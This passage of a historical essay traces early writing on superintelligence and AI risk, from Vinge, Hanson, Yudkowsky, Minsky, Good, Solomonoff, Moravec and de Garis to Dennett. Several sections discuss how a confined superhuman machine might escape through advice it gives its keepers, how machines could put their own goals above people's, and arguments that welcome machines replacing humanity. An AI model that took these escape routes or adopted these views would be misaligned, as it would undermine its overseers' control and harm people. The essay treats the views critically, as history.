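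Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws the machines only ensures that someone else gets them first. His one example of a ban was from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He did not discuss a treaty with inspections, or how easily a country could hide a project of this size. His conclusion depends on whether such a project could be hidden, because countries are much less afraid of falling behind when they can catch each other cheating.

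### Locks and rules

Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and that they were a threat. He proposed that their makers confine them physically or build rules into them, so that people could examine what the machines produced and use it safely.

Vinge answered with a thought experiment. Imagine that you are shut in your house, with only a narrow data link to your masters outside, and that they think a million times more slowly than you do. Then

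your time = their time × 1,000,000

While they spend a minute reading your last message, you have nearly two years to plan the next one. One of their days is a million of yours, or about 2,700 years. Vinge guessed that a mind like this would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside is more than 57,000 years for the mind inside. He thought that over such periods you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

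The calculation leaves out how little the imprisoned machine would know. If a keeper takes ten seconds to type a question, the machine has almost four months to think while it waits, but it may have to plan its escape using only a few pages of text about people it has never seen. The keepers can also pause the machine between questions so that it gains no extra time to think. Vinge made a stronger point only in passing, with the word "advice". People would build the machine because they wanted its help. Ignoring everything it told them would waste their money, but acting on its advice would already give it influence over the outside world, which was all that Good's machine of 1970 had needed.

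Vinge worried less about a mind that is merely faster than ours, which he called "weakly superhuman", than about a "strongly superhuman" mind, which would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to what was coming.

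Vinge gave built-in rules one paragraph. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous model. This is his argument against bans, applied to designers instead of governments. It may well be right, but Vinge did not estimate how much the rules would reduce the machine's ability, and a buyer might accept a small loss to avoid a machine that nobody can control. He still wrote that Asimov's dream was a wonderful one, and pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

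### Making people cleverer instead

Vinge had more hope for approaches that start with human beings, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this would probably be much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and engineers could build on a person without first working out what a person is. It was also already happening, mostly without anyone noticing. He guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

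Some of the projects Vinge proposed were modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer. Programmers could design software for difficult search problems that combined human intuition with machine calculation. Office networks could make a group of colleagues more effective than its members. Vinge thought progress was fastest on the internet, which might bring about the singularity before anything else did. Other projects were stranger. A direct link into the brain at only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus, and researchers might connect the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures to see how they developed.

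Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be clearly safer than building AI, but at the end of the paper he admitted that he could not say so. A friend who read the draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Millions of years of deadly competition have also shaped human nature, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with, as Vinge put it, "a kernel based on fang and talon". He was sure only that amplification might give people more options. He did not want AI research to receive less money or attention. He proposed a good deal of work for computer science departments, but none of it was on how to keep a superhuman machine under control.

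### The objections of 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that no single claim got a critical examination. So he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's argument in writing. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list.

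Few of the thirteen doubted that machines would one day be as intelligent as people. Vinge found this interesting because he usually heard that doubt elsewhere, and he made the sceptics' case himself. He suggested that software's maximum capability might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each millionfold improvement in computers would bring the same fixed gain. Large systems would keep failing because of their complexity. He offered this as a possibility, not a law, but on the list he ranked such a failure as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden takeoff. One sign that the singularity was probably on its way, he suggested, would be engineers giving up fully deterministic programs for methods more like biology. Engineers moved in that direction in the 2010s, with neural networks that they train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule.

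The runaway came in for the best criticism. Hanson described an engineer who sets out to make herself 1% smarter, and then does it again. Suppose that the first improvement takes a month and that each later one is equally hard. She works 1% faster every time, so the total for all the improvements she could ever make is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months

and her intelligence becomes infinite in less than nine years. But suppose that each improvement is 1% harder than the last. The extra difficulty then cancels the extra speed, every step takes a month, and her intelligence doubles about every six years without any explosion. If the steps get harder faster than that, she slows down.

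Hanson thought improvements in intelligence get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen at a steady rate through the twentieth century. Engineers had used ever better computers to design chips, but chips had not improved any faster as a result. Max More, who had founded the Extropians, added that even a superhuman thinker has to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and persuade other people to cooperate. He expected a surge of progress spread over years or decades.

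Vinge replied briefly that computers could already run some simulations faster than brains could, and that he found it plausible that the resulting speedup would look vertical to the people living through it. He hoped to be wrong, because a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) named timing as the central remaining issue and pressed Vinge on it. Hanson eventually gave up, having decided that Vinge had strong opinions about speed that he was unwilling to defend.

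Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued that computers had no visible effect on the growth figures because they still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking. Hanson allowed that once they did most of it, the total amount of thinking might double every two years, but he doubted that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Hanson had the stronger argument, but even at that rate the total would be 32 times larger after ten years, which would leave people very little time to correct a mistake.

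Vinge softened his claim that the world after the singularity would be unpredictable. He had liked to compare people after the singularity to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson objected that people, unlike goldfish, can think in abstractions, and so could probably grasp even a far superior mind in outline. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics and the theory of computation rule out some things for any machine. Bostrom's objection matters most for AI risk. He wrote that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could predict a good deal from the values that the first superintelligence's makers gave it, and that it would keep those values unless they made a serious mistake. He considered a machine whose sole aim was to turn the universe into park benches perfectly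 possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one.

Vinge settled for the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, while the unconscious part supplied extraordinary intuition. He still instinctively favoured the stronger claim, but agreed that if the change came slowly, thinking about what superhumans would be like was a matter of life and death.

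Several people doubted that the machines would take over. Nielsen said that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both have a fair claim to dominate the Earth because they need different parts of it. Vinge liked this argument and imagined superintelligences moving to the surface of a neutron star, but he worried about the "second and third rate superhumans" who might be stuck on Earth with humans. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, expected the superhuman few to keep depending on everyone else for physical necessities, but Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure.

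None of the thirteen argued for stopping the work, and none discussed the calculation about confinement. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, came closest to testing Vinge's view of competition when he noted that the nuclear powers had managed to discourage other countries from building bombs. Vinge described how competition might kill everyone. In his scenario, two states race to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed will win for ever. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to its last few hours, and both take enormous chances.

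### The Extropians and their rivals

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to change human beings radically. On their mailing list, which started in 1991, they discussed life extension, freezing the dead, digital money and superintelligence. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* puts the membership at only about a hundred and names Drexler, Bostrom, Finney and the roboticist Hans Moravec among them. Some learned of the singularity through fiction. Finney (1998) said in a post to the list that he had first encountered the idea in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters return from suspended animation to find the Earth empty of people.

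Most of the early Extropians were libertarians. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023) describes them as often openly hostile to the idea of government and eager to speed up new technologies. Bell and Taillandier, who worked through the list's archive, find in *Cosmos-Politanism* that these Extropians rejected state sovereignty. People with these politics were unlikely to dispute Vinge's view that a ban would fail. They were also poorly placed to ask what a government might do about a dangerous machine.

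In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted scholars and policymakers to take the subject seriously, and Gleiberman argues that the Extropians' politics had by then become a liability. Bell and Taillandier see a lasting division between the libertarians and a wing, represented by Bostrom, that wants states and markets to govern technology together worldwide.

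Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces transhumanism to a desire for new capacities that is as old as the human species. Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, dates it much later. Her *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) studies mainly American sources from the 1960s onward and places transhumanism among the attempts to remake liberalism after the Second World War. She finds three posthuman futures in these sources. In the one she calls Promethean, free individuals remake themselves with technology. In the spontaneous future, progress comes from markets, which use knowledge that no single planner has. In the scalar future, people reason about the sum of everyone's interests over the very long term.

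These distinctions help explain why a group that talked constantly about superintelligence talked so little about preventing a disaster. If individuals or markets make the future, no one has the job of keeping it safe. Preventing disaster has an obvious place only in the scalar version, where someone adds up what humanity as a whole stands to lose. In another essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier follows transhumanist writing from utopias to warnings of catastrophe, and treats the concern with existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) as one of several competing visions of the posthuman future.

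### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager when he put his essay *Staring into the Singularity* on the web in 1996. He had read *True Names* and decided at once what to do with his life. The essay opens with a simple sum. Suppose that computers as intelligent as people need two years to double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months:

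2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years the speed is infinite. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change in how fast computers improved. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum to illustrate feedback, and that the real case rested on machines that think better, not only faster. When Hanson tried to bring the debate back to Vinge's own version of the idea, Yudkowsky replied in another post that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it.

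He wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible. According to a hostile article, Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, he first expected it in 2021. By 1998 he had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date. In Hanson's discussion he declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He did not know whether superintelligences would improve us or take us apart for our atoms, and he was prepared to accept either. He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence will find them more reliably than we can, so if it kills us it will have an excellent reason. He admitted that if they don't, he could be suicidally wrong.

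He therefore advised programmers not to give a machine fixed goals, such as serving humans, because the words might come to mean something else to it, and "humans" might end up including robots. They should give it only provisional goals that depend on its own reasoning, so that if the reasoning went wrong, the goals would collapse and the machine would stop. He credited the worry about shifting meanings to the science fiction writers Asimov and Greg Egan.

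Vinge strongly sympathized with Yudkowsky's views, and distrusted them for that reason. Yudkowsky claimed that the singularity was both good and inevitable, and Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies had included the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to build a superintelligence, though by the time Muehlhauser ran it, it was devoted to AI risk. Within a year of founding it, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that a superintelligence would automatically be good. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether such a mind would act benevolently and what design would make it do so, but he still intended to build one. Gleiberman quotes a 2002 appeal to donors in which the institute described the singularity as the most effective way to do good with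 a given sum of money.

Gleiberman regards the turn to safety as a strategy that made transhumanists respectable while they kept promoting the same technologies. Her best evidence is a 2002 paper in which James Hughes, another transhumanist, recommended nearly the same strategy. Her explanation fits Yudkowsky less well, since *Creating Friendly AI* came out in 2001 and he had gained nothing by being so frank in 1998. He has also since given up on the project. In a recent debate among former Extropians, reported in Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, he called Friendly AI a failure and thought that controlling the machines had become nearly impossible.

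### Outside the universities

All of these people could take part without academic approval. A novelist, two physicists, an economist and a teenager could argue with each other as equals. Hanson could go from written comments to public debate without waiting for a journal, and Yudkowsky could change his mind in public without losing a job. They could also discuss questions that belonged to no academic department, such as what a superintelligence would value, and did so years before most philosophers.

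However, nobody had to finish the work they started. Hanson had designed his discussion to keep people to a single argument, but he complained during it that they preferred their own versions of the singularity. When he gave up on the question of speed, no student or colleague had any reason to take it over, and nobody tried to work out whether confinement could be made safe. Of the 34 people he invited, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were among those who sent no comment. Good, who had first described the intelligence explosion and was by then in his eighties, sent none either, so he had no part in the most careful discussion of it up to that time.

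A large public heard of the danger only in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, a remedy Vinge had thought hopeless. Academic philosophers took longer. In 2012, Chalmers published *The Singularity*, his reply to a symposium on his analysis of the intelligence explosion. Other scholars had written 26 papers for the symposium, twice the number of comments Hanson had collected.

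## What did AI researchers who expected superhuman machines conclude?

A few scientists wrote about superhuman machines well before the Extropians took up Vinge's paper, and they published in unusual places. Marvin Minsky published his clearest warning at the back of a science fiction book. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, published in a management journal, and Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial neural networks, published in a philosophy review. They mostly agreed that machines would overtake people, but disagreed about whether this would be a disaster.

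### Minsky's genie

Minsky's afterword to the 1984 edition of *True Names* is mostly about the human mind, but it also covers the dangers of a change he expected in programming. Programmers had to spell out every step of a procedure. Minsky predicted that people would instead express what they wanted through gestures, examples or something like everyday speech, and large "intention-understanding" programs would write the code. He looked forward to this because users care about what a program does, not how it works, but he saw three serious risks in it.

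A person who gives a machine only a goal leaves it to choose the means, and the more means it can choose from, the more accidents are possible. Minsky warned that people might discover too late that the machine had misinterpreted their goals. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener had used in 1960. Wiener had worried mainly about machines that act too fast for anyone to correct them. Minsky's warning also applies to slow machines, because people who no longer understand how a machine carries out their wishes may not recognise a mistake even when they have time to correct it.

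Minsky also thought that people deceive themselves about what they want. He rejected as "pre-Freudian" their belief that they know their own wishes perfectly well and just can't put them into words. If that belief were true, a better language for stating goals would solve the problem. In his theory, which he was about to publish as *The Society of Mind*, a brain contains perhaps a hundred different kinds of computer, and the conscious part steers the others without understanding them. If he was right, nobody has a complete list of wishes in their head for a machine to read. In a later revision, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, he added that "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." Wiener had told people to make sure that a machine's purpose was the one they really desired, but Minsky doubted that they had any such purpose to check it against.

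Minsky's "ultimate risk" was a program that pursues goals and keeps making itself more powerful. He thought people would want one for the power, but also to avoid having to work out what they wanted. He suggested that anyone who got three wishes from a genie would first ask it to tell them what they wanted most. That would let the genie choose their goals as well as how to reach them. Minsky wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such a powerful machine to put its goals ahead of ours.

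Minsky supported this claim with four machines from fiction. Williamson's robots protect people from themselves, and Colossus protects them from an enemy. HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, considers people inadequate to their own mission, and Vinge's Mailman has motives of its own. The examples fit the claim loosely, because the first three machines pursue something like what their makers asked for and so illustrate misinterpreted goals better than self-improvement. Stories can also make an idea clear without showing that it is likely. Minsky gave no other reason to think that the slightest accident would be enough. He came closer to giving one eight years later, in the two chapters that Harrison and the editor cut from *The Turing Option*.

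He proposed no remedy either. At the end of the afterword he said AI research should concentrate on finding good ways to connect structures with functions through symbols. This was a plan for making machines intelligent, and he did not connect it to any of the three risks.

### Good's ethical machine

Good had sketched a remedy in 1982 that suits people who cannot state their wishes. He proposed giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics. The machine would work out one or more consistent general theories from these, detailed enough to deduce the probable consequences in most realistic situations.

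This approach is attractive because nobody has to define "harm" or "human", the terms over which the rules of Asimov's and Williamson's robots go wrong. Most people recognise decent behaviour more easily than they can define it. But several theories can fit all the examples and still give different answers in a case that no example covers, and Good's phrase "one or more" allows for this. A superhuman machine would run into many such cases. It would also learn only what people have called ethical. If its examples had come from the books of 1750, they would have included many defences of slavery that were considered respectable at the time.

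Good's proposal also leaves out motive. A machine could predict exactly what people would call ethical and have no inclination to do it. Good had said in 1970 that the machine's motivation was the thing to watch.

Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes I. J. Good as saying that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years, so one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. This has the same flaw as his hope in 1965 for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, because people would have to trust the machine's ethics before anyone had given it any.

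### Solomonoff does the sums

Good had called the intelligence explosion unquestionable without saying how fast it would be. Solomonoff (1985), who had founded a mathematical theory of prediction called algorithmic information theory, tried to work out the speed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, and guessed that finding one would take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. Within another five or ten years, machines would be able to improve themselves and learn from ordinary English text. A few years after that, a machine would come close to human ability in fields such as mathematics and science.

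Progress would then speed up, because people can copy a machine. Training the first one would be very expensive, but people could copy its memory directly into the next. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for all progress in computer science. He expected it to take little more than ten years to build 10,000 copies of the machine, which together would have about the ability of that whole community.

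He then wrote down how the community would grow once machines had joined it. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machines:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The first equation says that the community grows as fast as the money adds machines to it. According to the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers are working on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 doubles the power a dollar buys every four years, which was his own estimate of the rate at the time. A community twice as large would do it in two. Together the equations give

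dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the square, *c* becomes infinite in a finite time at any positive rate of spending. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much ability as the entire original community has, and Solomonoff calculated that *c* would become infinite in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting spending by 99% would therefore add only about 17 years.

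Solomonoff's own scenario uses the middle figure. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If prices kept halving every four years, the same machines would cost about $100 million by 2025. Anyone who then spent $10 million a year on more of them would reach the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those years. In that case, he wrote, people might have to absorb the equivalent of relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

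He had second thoughts after finishing the paper and printed them at the end. He might have underestimated the cost of hardware equivalent to the brain by a factor of three to ten. But he had probably overestimated the machinery needed to match the community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than two people in conversation.

A more serious doubt concerns the second equation. Extra researchers may not make computing improve any faster, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. In that case, computing power per dollar keeps doubling every four years. With Solomonoff's spending, the community is only about 4.3 times its original size after 11 years, and it takes about 30 years to grow a hundredfold. Hanson told Vinge something similar in 1998. There would then be no explosion, though a hundredfold increase within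 one working life would still be an enormous change.

Solomonoff worried that people would not be able to keep up with the machines' inventions. He pointed out that people had used nuclear energy badly despite having decades to think about it. He wanted intelligent machines to explain each new technology in terms people could understand, and thought people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not explain. He also wanted the machines to predict the results of social policies. But publishing a prediction can change what happens, so any of several predictions might come true if someone published it, including some in which many people got hurt and others in which nobody did. Solomonoff suggested giving the machines "ethical guidelines" for choosing between the predictions, or letting a person decide which one to publish.

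This is the closest he came to asking what the machines themselves might want. His safeguards all consist of advice from the machines, and in 1970 Good had already described a machine that took over by giving advice.

The mathematician Jack Schwartz thought much less of AI's prospects, but in a 1987 paper on its limits he also saw little reason to doubt that, if anyone could create AI at all, the first successes might lead swiftly to superintelligence. People had always had a near-monopoly on higher intelligence, he noted, and losing it would mean "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, disputed the paper's research advice in his *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Schwartz wanted researchers to pick out sharply defined problems and find algorithms for them, and McCarthy replied that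 too little of intelligence comes in that form. Schwartz's prediction about superintelligence was conditional, so it did not commit him to doing anything. Someone who thinks AI is a very long way off can accept that superintelligence would follow it quickly and still see no reason to prepare.

### Machines as children

Other researchers thought that replacement might be a good outcome. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that twenty years earlier AI specialists had talked about replacing the human mind, which they called a "meat machine", and creating a new species for the planet. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known defence of replacement in *Mind Children* (1988).

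Moravec based his forecasts on a comparison between robots and animals. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) put industrial machines without computers at the level of single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots at the level of simple invertebrates. He expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful during the 1990s, enough for a robot to sense and move like a reptile. In *Superhumanism*, Platt reports that Moravec expected robots to be as smart as people by 2040 and then to replace humans as the dominant form of life.

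He did not play down the danger. In *Mind Children* he said that intelligent machines threaten our existence, and that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in any competition with them. He gave this argument for building them anyway:

1. Sooner or later something will happen that could destroy us, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid, the expansion of the sun or a black hole.
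2. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture is better at detecting such dangers and dealing with them.
3. The larger the disaster, the less often it happens.
4. So a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving for ever.
5. We therefore have very little choice about building intelligent machines, if our culture is to remain viable.

The mathematics of the fourth step is sound, although the step sounds like wishful thinking. Suppose a culture faces a 10% risk of destruction every century. Its chance of surviving fifty centuries is about 0.5%, and it is certain to be destroyed eventually. If growth instead halves the risk each century, starting from 10%, the culture's chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

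Moravec's argument shifts from the survival of people to the survival of a culture. If machines have displaced people by the time the asteroid arrives, only the machines will escape. For people, the plan exchanges mostly remote dangers for displacement by machines, which Moravec expected within about fifty years. The sun will not swallow the Earth for billions of years, and asteroids big enough to wipe out humanity are extremely rare, so neither is a reason to hurry. A virus might well come sooner, but Moravec would have to show that people need machines capable of replacing them to fight it, and that the machines are less dangerous than the disease.

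If the machines decide to look after us, the argument does imply that humans will survive. According to Platt, Moravec was not worried, because he thought the robots would love us. But someone would have to build that love into them, which is the problem Minsky and Good had found so hard. Platt also reports Moravec asking whether we really want more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". That is a very different reason to be calm, because it depends on thinking that human history is not worth continuing rather than on the robots' affection.

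In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) argued that people might also survive by becoming machines. He noted that better health care had raised the average human lifespan but not the maximum, which seemed to stop near 115 years. Surgeons could already replace some worn-out organs. They could not swap one brain for another without losing the person, but Minsky thought nanotechnology would eventually let them replace a brain's parts and add new ones.

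He thought a person's memories might take up surprisingly little space. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed many memory experiments and found that people never retained more than about two bits per second over any long stretch. At that rate, twelve hours a day for a hundred years comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold.

Minsky argued that once people had replaced every part of themselves, they would have turned themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them" and preferred Moravec's phrase "mind-children". He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, but that "they will be our children".

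This conflates gradually replacing a person's brain with designing a new mind. A person who replaces her brain bit by bit, and remembers her life throughout, has a reasonable claim to be the same person at the end. But a mind that engineers design from scratch does not continue anybody's life, and it may share none of its makers' values. Minsky expected that such minds could think a million times faster than we do, and they would be "them" in every way that matters to someone worried about AI risk. In his 1984 afterword he had wondered whether even a machine copy of a particular person would be a real extension of that person or a new thing that resembled them. He did not return to that doubt in 1994.

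The comparison with children does not settle much either. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because the parents will die anyway, but few would accept their children forcing them out of their home. Human children are also born with human instincts, whereas somebody has to choose a machine's. Minsky knew how badly this could go, since in his cut chapters from *The Turing Option* Brian repeatedly fails to give a single robot decent values. In the article he asks what our mind-children should know, how many we should make and who should decide what they are like. He lists these questions with population and genetic choice as problems that existing ethical systems cannot handle, and leaves them open.

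Minsky had expressed mixed feelings about control before. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes an earlier remark in which he said it was unreasonable to suppose people would always be able to compete with machines. He left open whether people could keep some control over them, and added "assuming that we would want to".

Minsky tried the article's ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. They worried about boredom and about outliving their friends. His scientist friends mostly had no such worries and wanted several more centuries to work on their problems. The public's attitude troubled Minsky, who suggested that people so resigned to death might be dangerous. But the poll is also a problem for his "we", because most of the people he asked did not want the long lives that were supposed to make the change worthwhile.

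### De Garis expects a war

Hugo de Garis took this kind of disagreement much more seriously and thought it might end in war. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) called for a world conference on the "artilect" (short for "artificial intellect"), his name for an ultraintelligent machine. The article appeared in *AI Magazine*, where researchers in the field could easily have seen it.

The next year, de Garis (1990) gave philosophers his reasons in *The 21st. Century Artilect*. He expected engineers to build true electronic brains within one or two generations. He compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom had thought hard about life in a nuclear age. He wrote that an atomic bomb at least has the advantage of being "totally stupid", so people can control it.

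De Garis thought that artilects would improve themselves by making random changes to their own structure and keeping the ones that worked. Any mind has some top-level structure that judges everything else, but nothing higher to judge changes to that structure. The only test left might be whether the changed machine survives, so an artilect could lose whatever sympathy for people its makers had given it. If materials ran short, it might decide to get rid of the "hungriest" of the inferior species. He thought Asimov's Laws were useless for machines that alter themselves at random.

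The weak point in de Garis's argument is the randomness, because a machine clever enough to redesign itself has good reason not to change its own goals at random. That is why Minsky's Robin locks them away. De Garis also makes part of his conclusion true by definition, because he says that a machine that stays obedient is not an artilect. His argument is stronger for a population of machines that make imperfect copies of themselves. The ones that happened to care most about surviving and copying themselves would tend to multiply, even if most of the others wanted to keep their original goals.

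De Garis predicted that politics in the twenty-first century would divide over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would want to let them evolve freely and spread into space, and might regard holding back the next stage of evolution as a crime. "Terras" would want humans to remain dominant on Earth. He expected a bitter, planet-wide military conflict between the two groups. He doubted that a ban would come in time, because it would need a world state to enforce it and armies would insist on building artilects before the other side did. Even so, he thought the danger was a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world government, and he called for a new branch of applied moral philosophy to study the problem.

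De Garis saw one possible solution in sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences. He admitted that the artilects might come back. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the Extropians that this future was somewhat similar to Moravec's, in which machines living in space would leave the Earth alone. Moravec expected that stability to be temporary.

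De Garis did not choose a side in the essay, though he later headed the Brain Builder Group, a laboratory group in Kyoto. Moravec and Minsky wrote as if everyone would come to see the machines as their children, but de Garis did not.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote little about AI risk in his popular books on intelligent machines. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) does not mention it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race to expand our minds and our knowledge.

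### Replacement as success

If machines are our rightful heirs, a machine that displaces people has not malfunctioned, and a safety researcher has nothing to fix. Moravec went further and argued that holding machines back is dangerous, because a culture that does so stays exposed to viruses and asteroids. Anyone who accepted this argument had a reason to make robots more capable and not to spend years restraining them. In 1998 the young Yudkowsky similarly put the singularity ahead of humanity.

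The successor view can explain only part of the delay. Good wanted machines that served people, Solomonoff wanted people to understand what the machines gave them, and de Garis expected a war, but none of them started a lasting research effort on control either. We also have no good count of how many AI researchers held the successor view, and Minsky, who did, also had the fears he described in his 1984 afterword. Still, Minsky and Moravec worked at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, two of the leading centres of AI research, where they could have interested students in the problem. Solomonoff worked outside the universities, which made this much harder for him.

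## What did academic philosophers argue about dangerous machines?

Minsky and Moravec left open the philosophical questions of what a machine ought to value and whether it could be a person. Between 1984 and 1998, a few philosophers wrote about machines that go wrong, and de Garis published his forecast of a war in a philosophy review. Most of the philosophers wrote about dangers other than Good's, describing machines that blow themselves up, mistake the moon for missiles or suffer because of what their makers have done. John Leslie and Nick Bostrom came closest to Good's worry, but neither gave it much space before 2000.

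### The robot that forgot the bomb

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, opened *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has failed to work out that the bomb will come out with the battery.

The designers' next robot, R1D1, works out the side effects of whatever it plans to do. The bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the door until the bomb explodes. When they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, each of which it first had to identify as irrelevant.

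Dennett called this the frame problem, a term that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had coined for something narrower. If a robot reasons by logic, its programmers must tell it what each action changes and leaves unchanged. For example, moving a blue block leaves it blue. They need a rule like this for nearly every pairing of an action with a property, so a robot with 50 kinds of action and 1,000 properties to track needs up to 50,000 rules, nearly all of them for properties that the action doesn't change. If the programmers instead let the robot assume that nothing changes unless they have said so, it makes R1's mistake. It carries a plate to the table and believes that the turkey on the plate is still in the kitchen.

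Dennett's wider argument goes like this:

1. An intelligent agent chooses what to do by predicting what its actions will bring about.
2. Almost anything it knows could matter to some prediction, but very little of it matters to any particular one.
3. The agent has no time to go through everything it knows, even to set the irrelevant parts aside.
4. So it must ignore most of its knowledge without examining it, and still notice the bomb.

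He offered no solution. More knowledge wouldn't help, because a robot that knew the exact probability of every effect would still have to pick out the relevant facts, such as the 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon, from irrelevant ones, such as the near-certain absence of live elephants.

McCarthy thought Dennett had mixed up two problems. In his notes on the paper, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he wrote that new logics, which let a program draw a conclusion and withdraw it when it learns more, had essentially solved the narrow problem. He wanted another name for the wide one, though he agreed with almost everything else. Lormand was harsher in *Framing the frame problem* (1990), arguing that Dennett's puzzle only superficially resembles AI's frame problem and that slight variations on familiar AI methods would easily solve it. Both objections weaken the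 reading of the three robots as proof that AI must fail, a claim Dennett never made, but neither shows that anyone had built a robot that could cope with an ordinary kitchen.

Dennett treated the robots' failures as a puzzle about intelligence, and the only victims in his story are robots. A robot that misses side effects can hurt people, but the remedy is to make it more intelligent, and Good and Minsky were worried about machines that are already intelligent. R1 would have left the bomb behind if it had thought of it, because its goal was to survive. If the bomb had threatened only a cleaner in the corridor, solving the frame problem might have let a robot foresee the explosion, but it wouldn't have given the robot a reason to protect the cleaner.

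### Mistaking the moon for missiles

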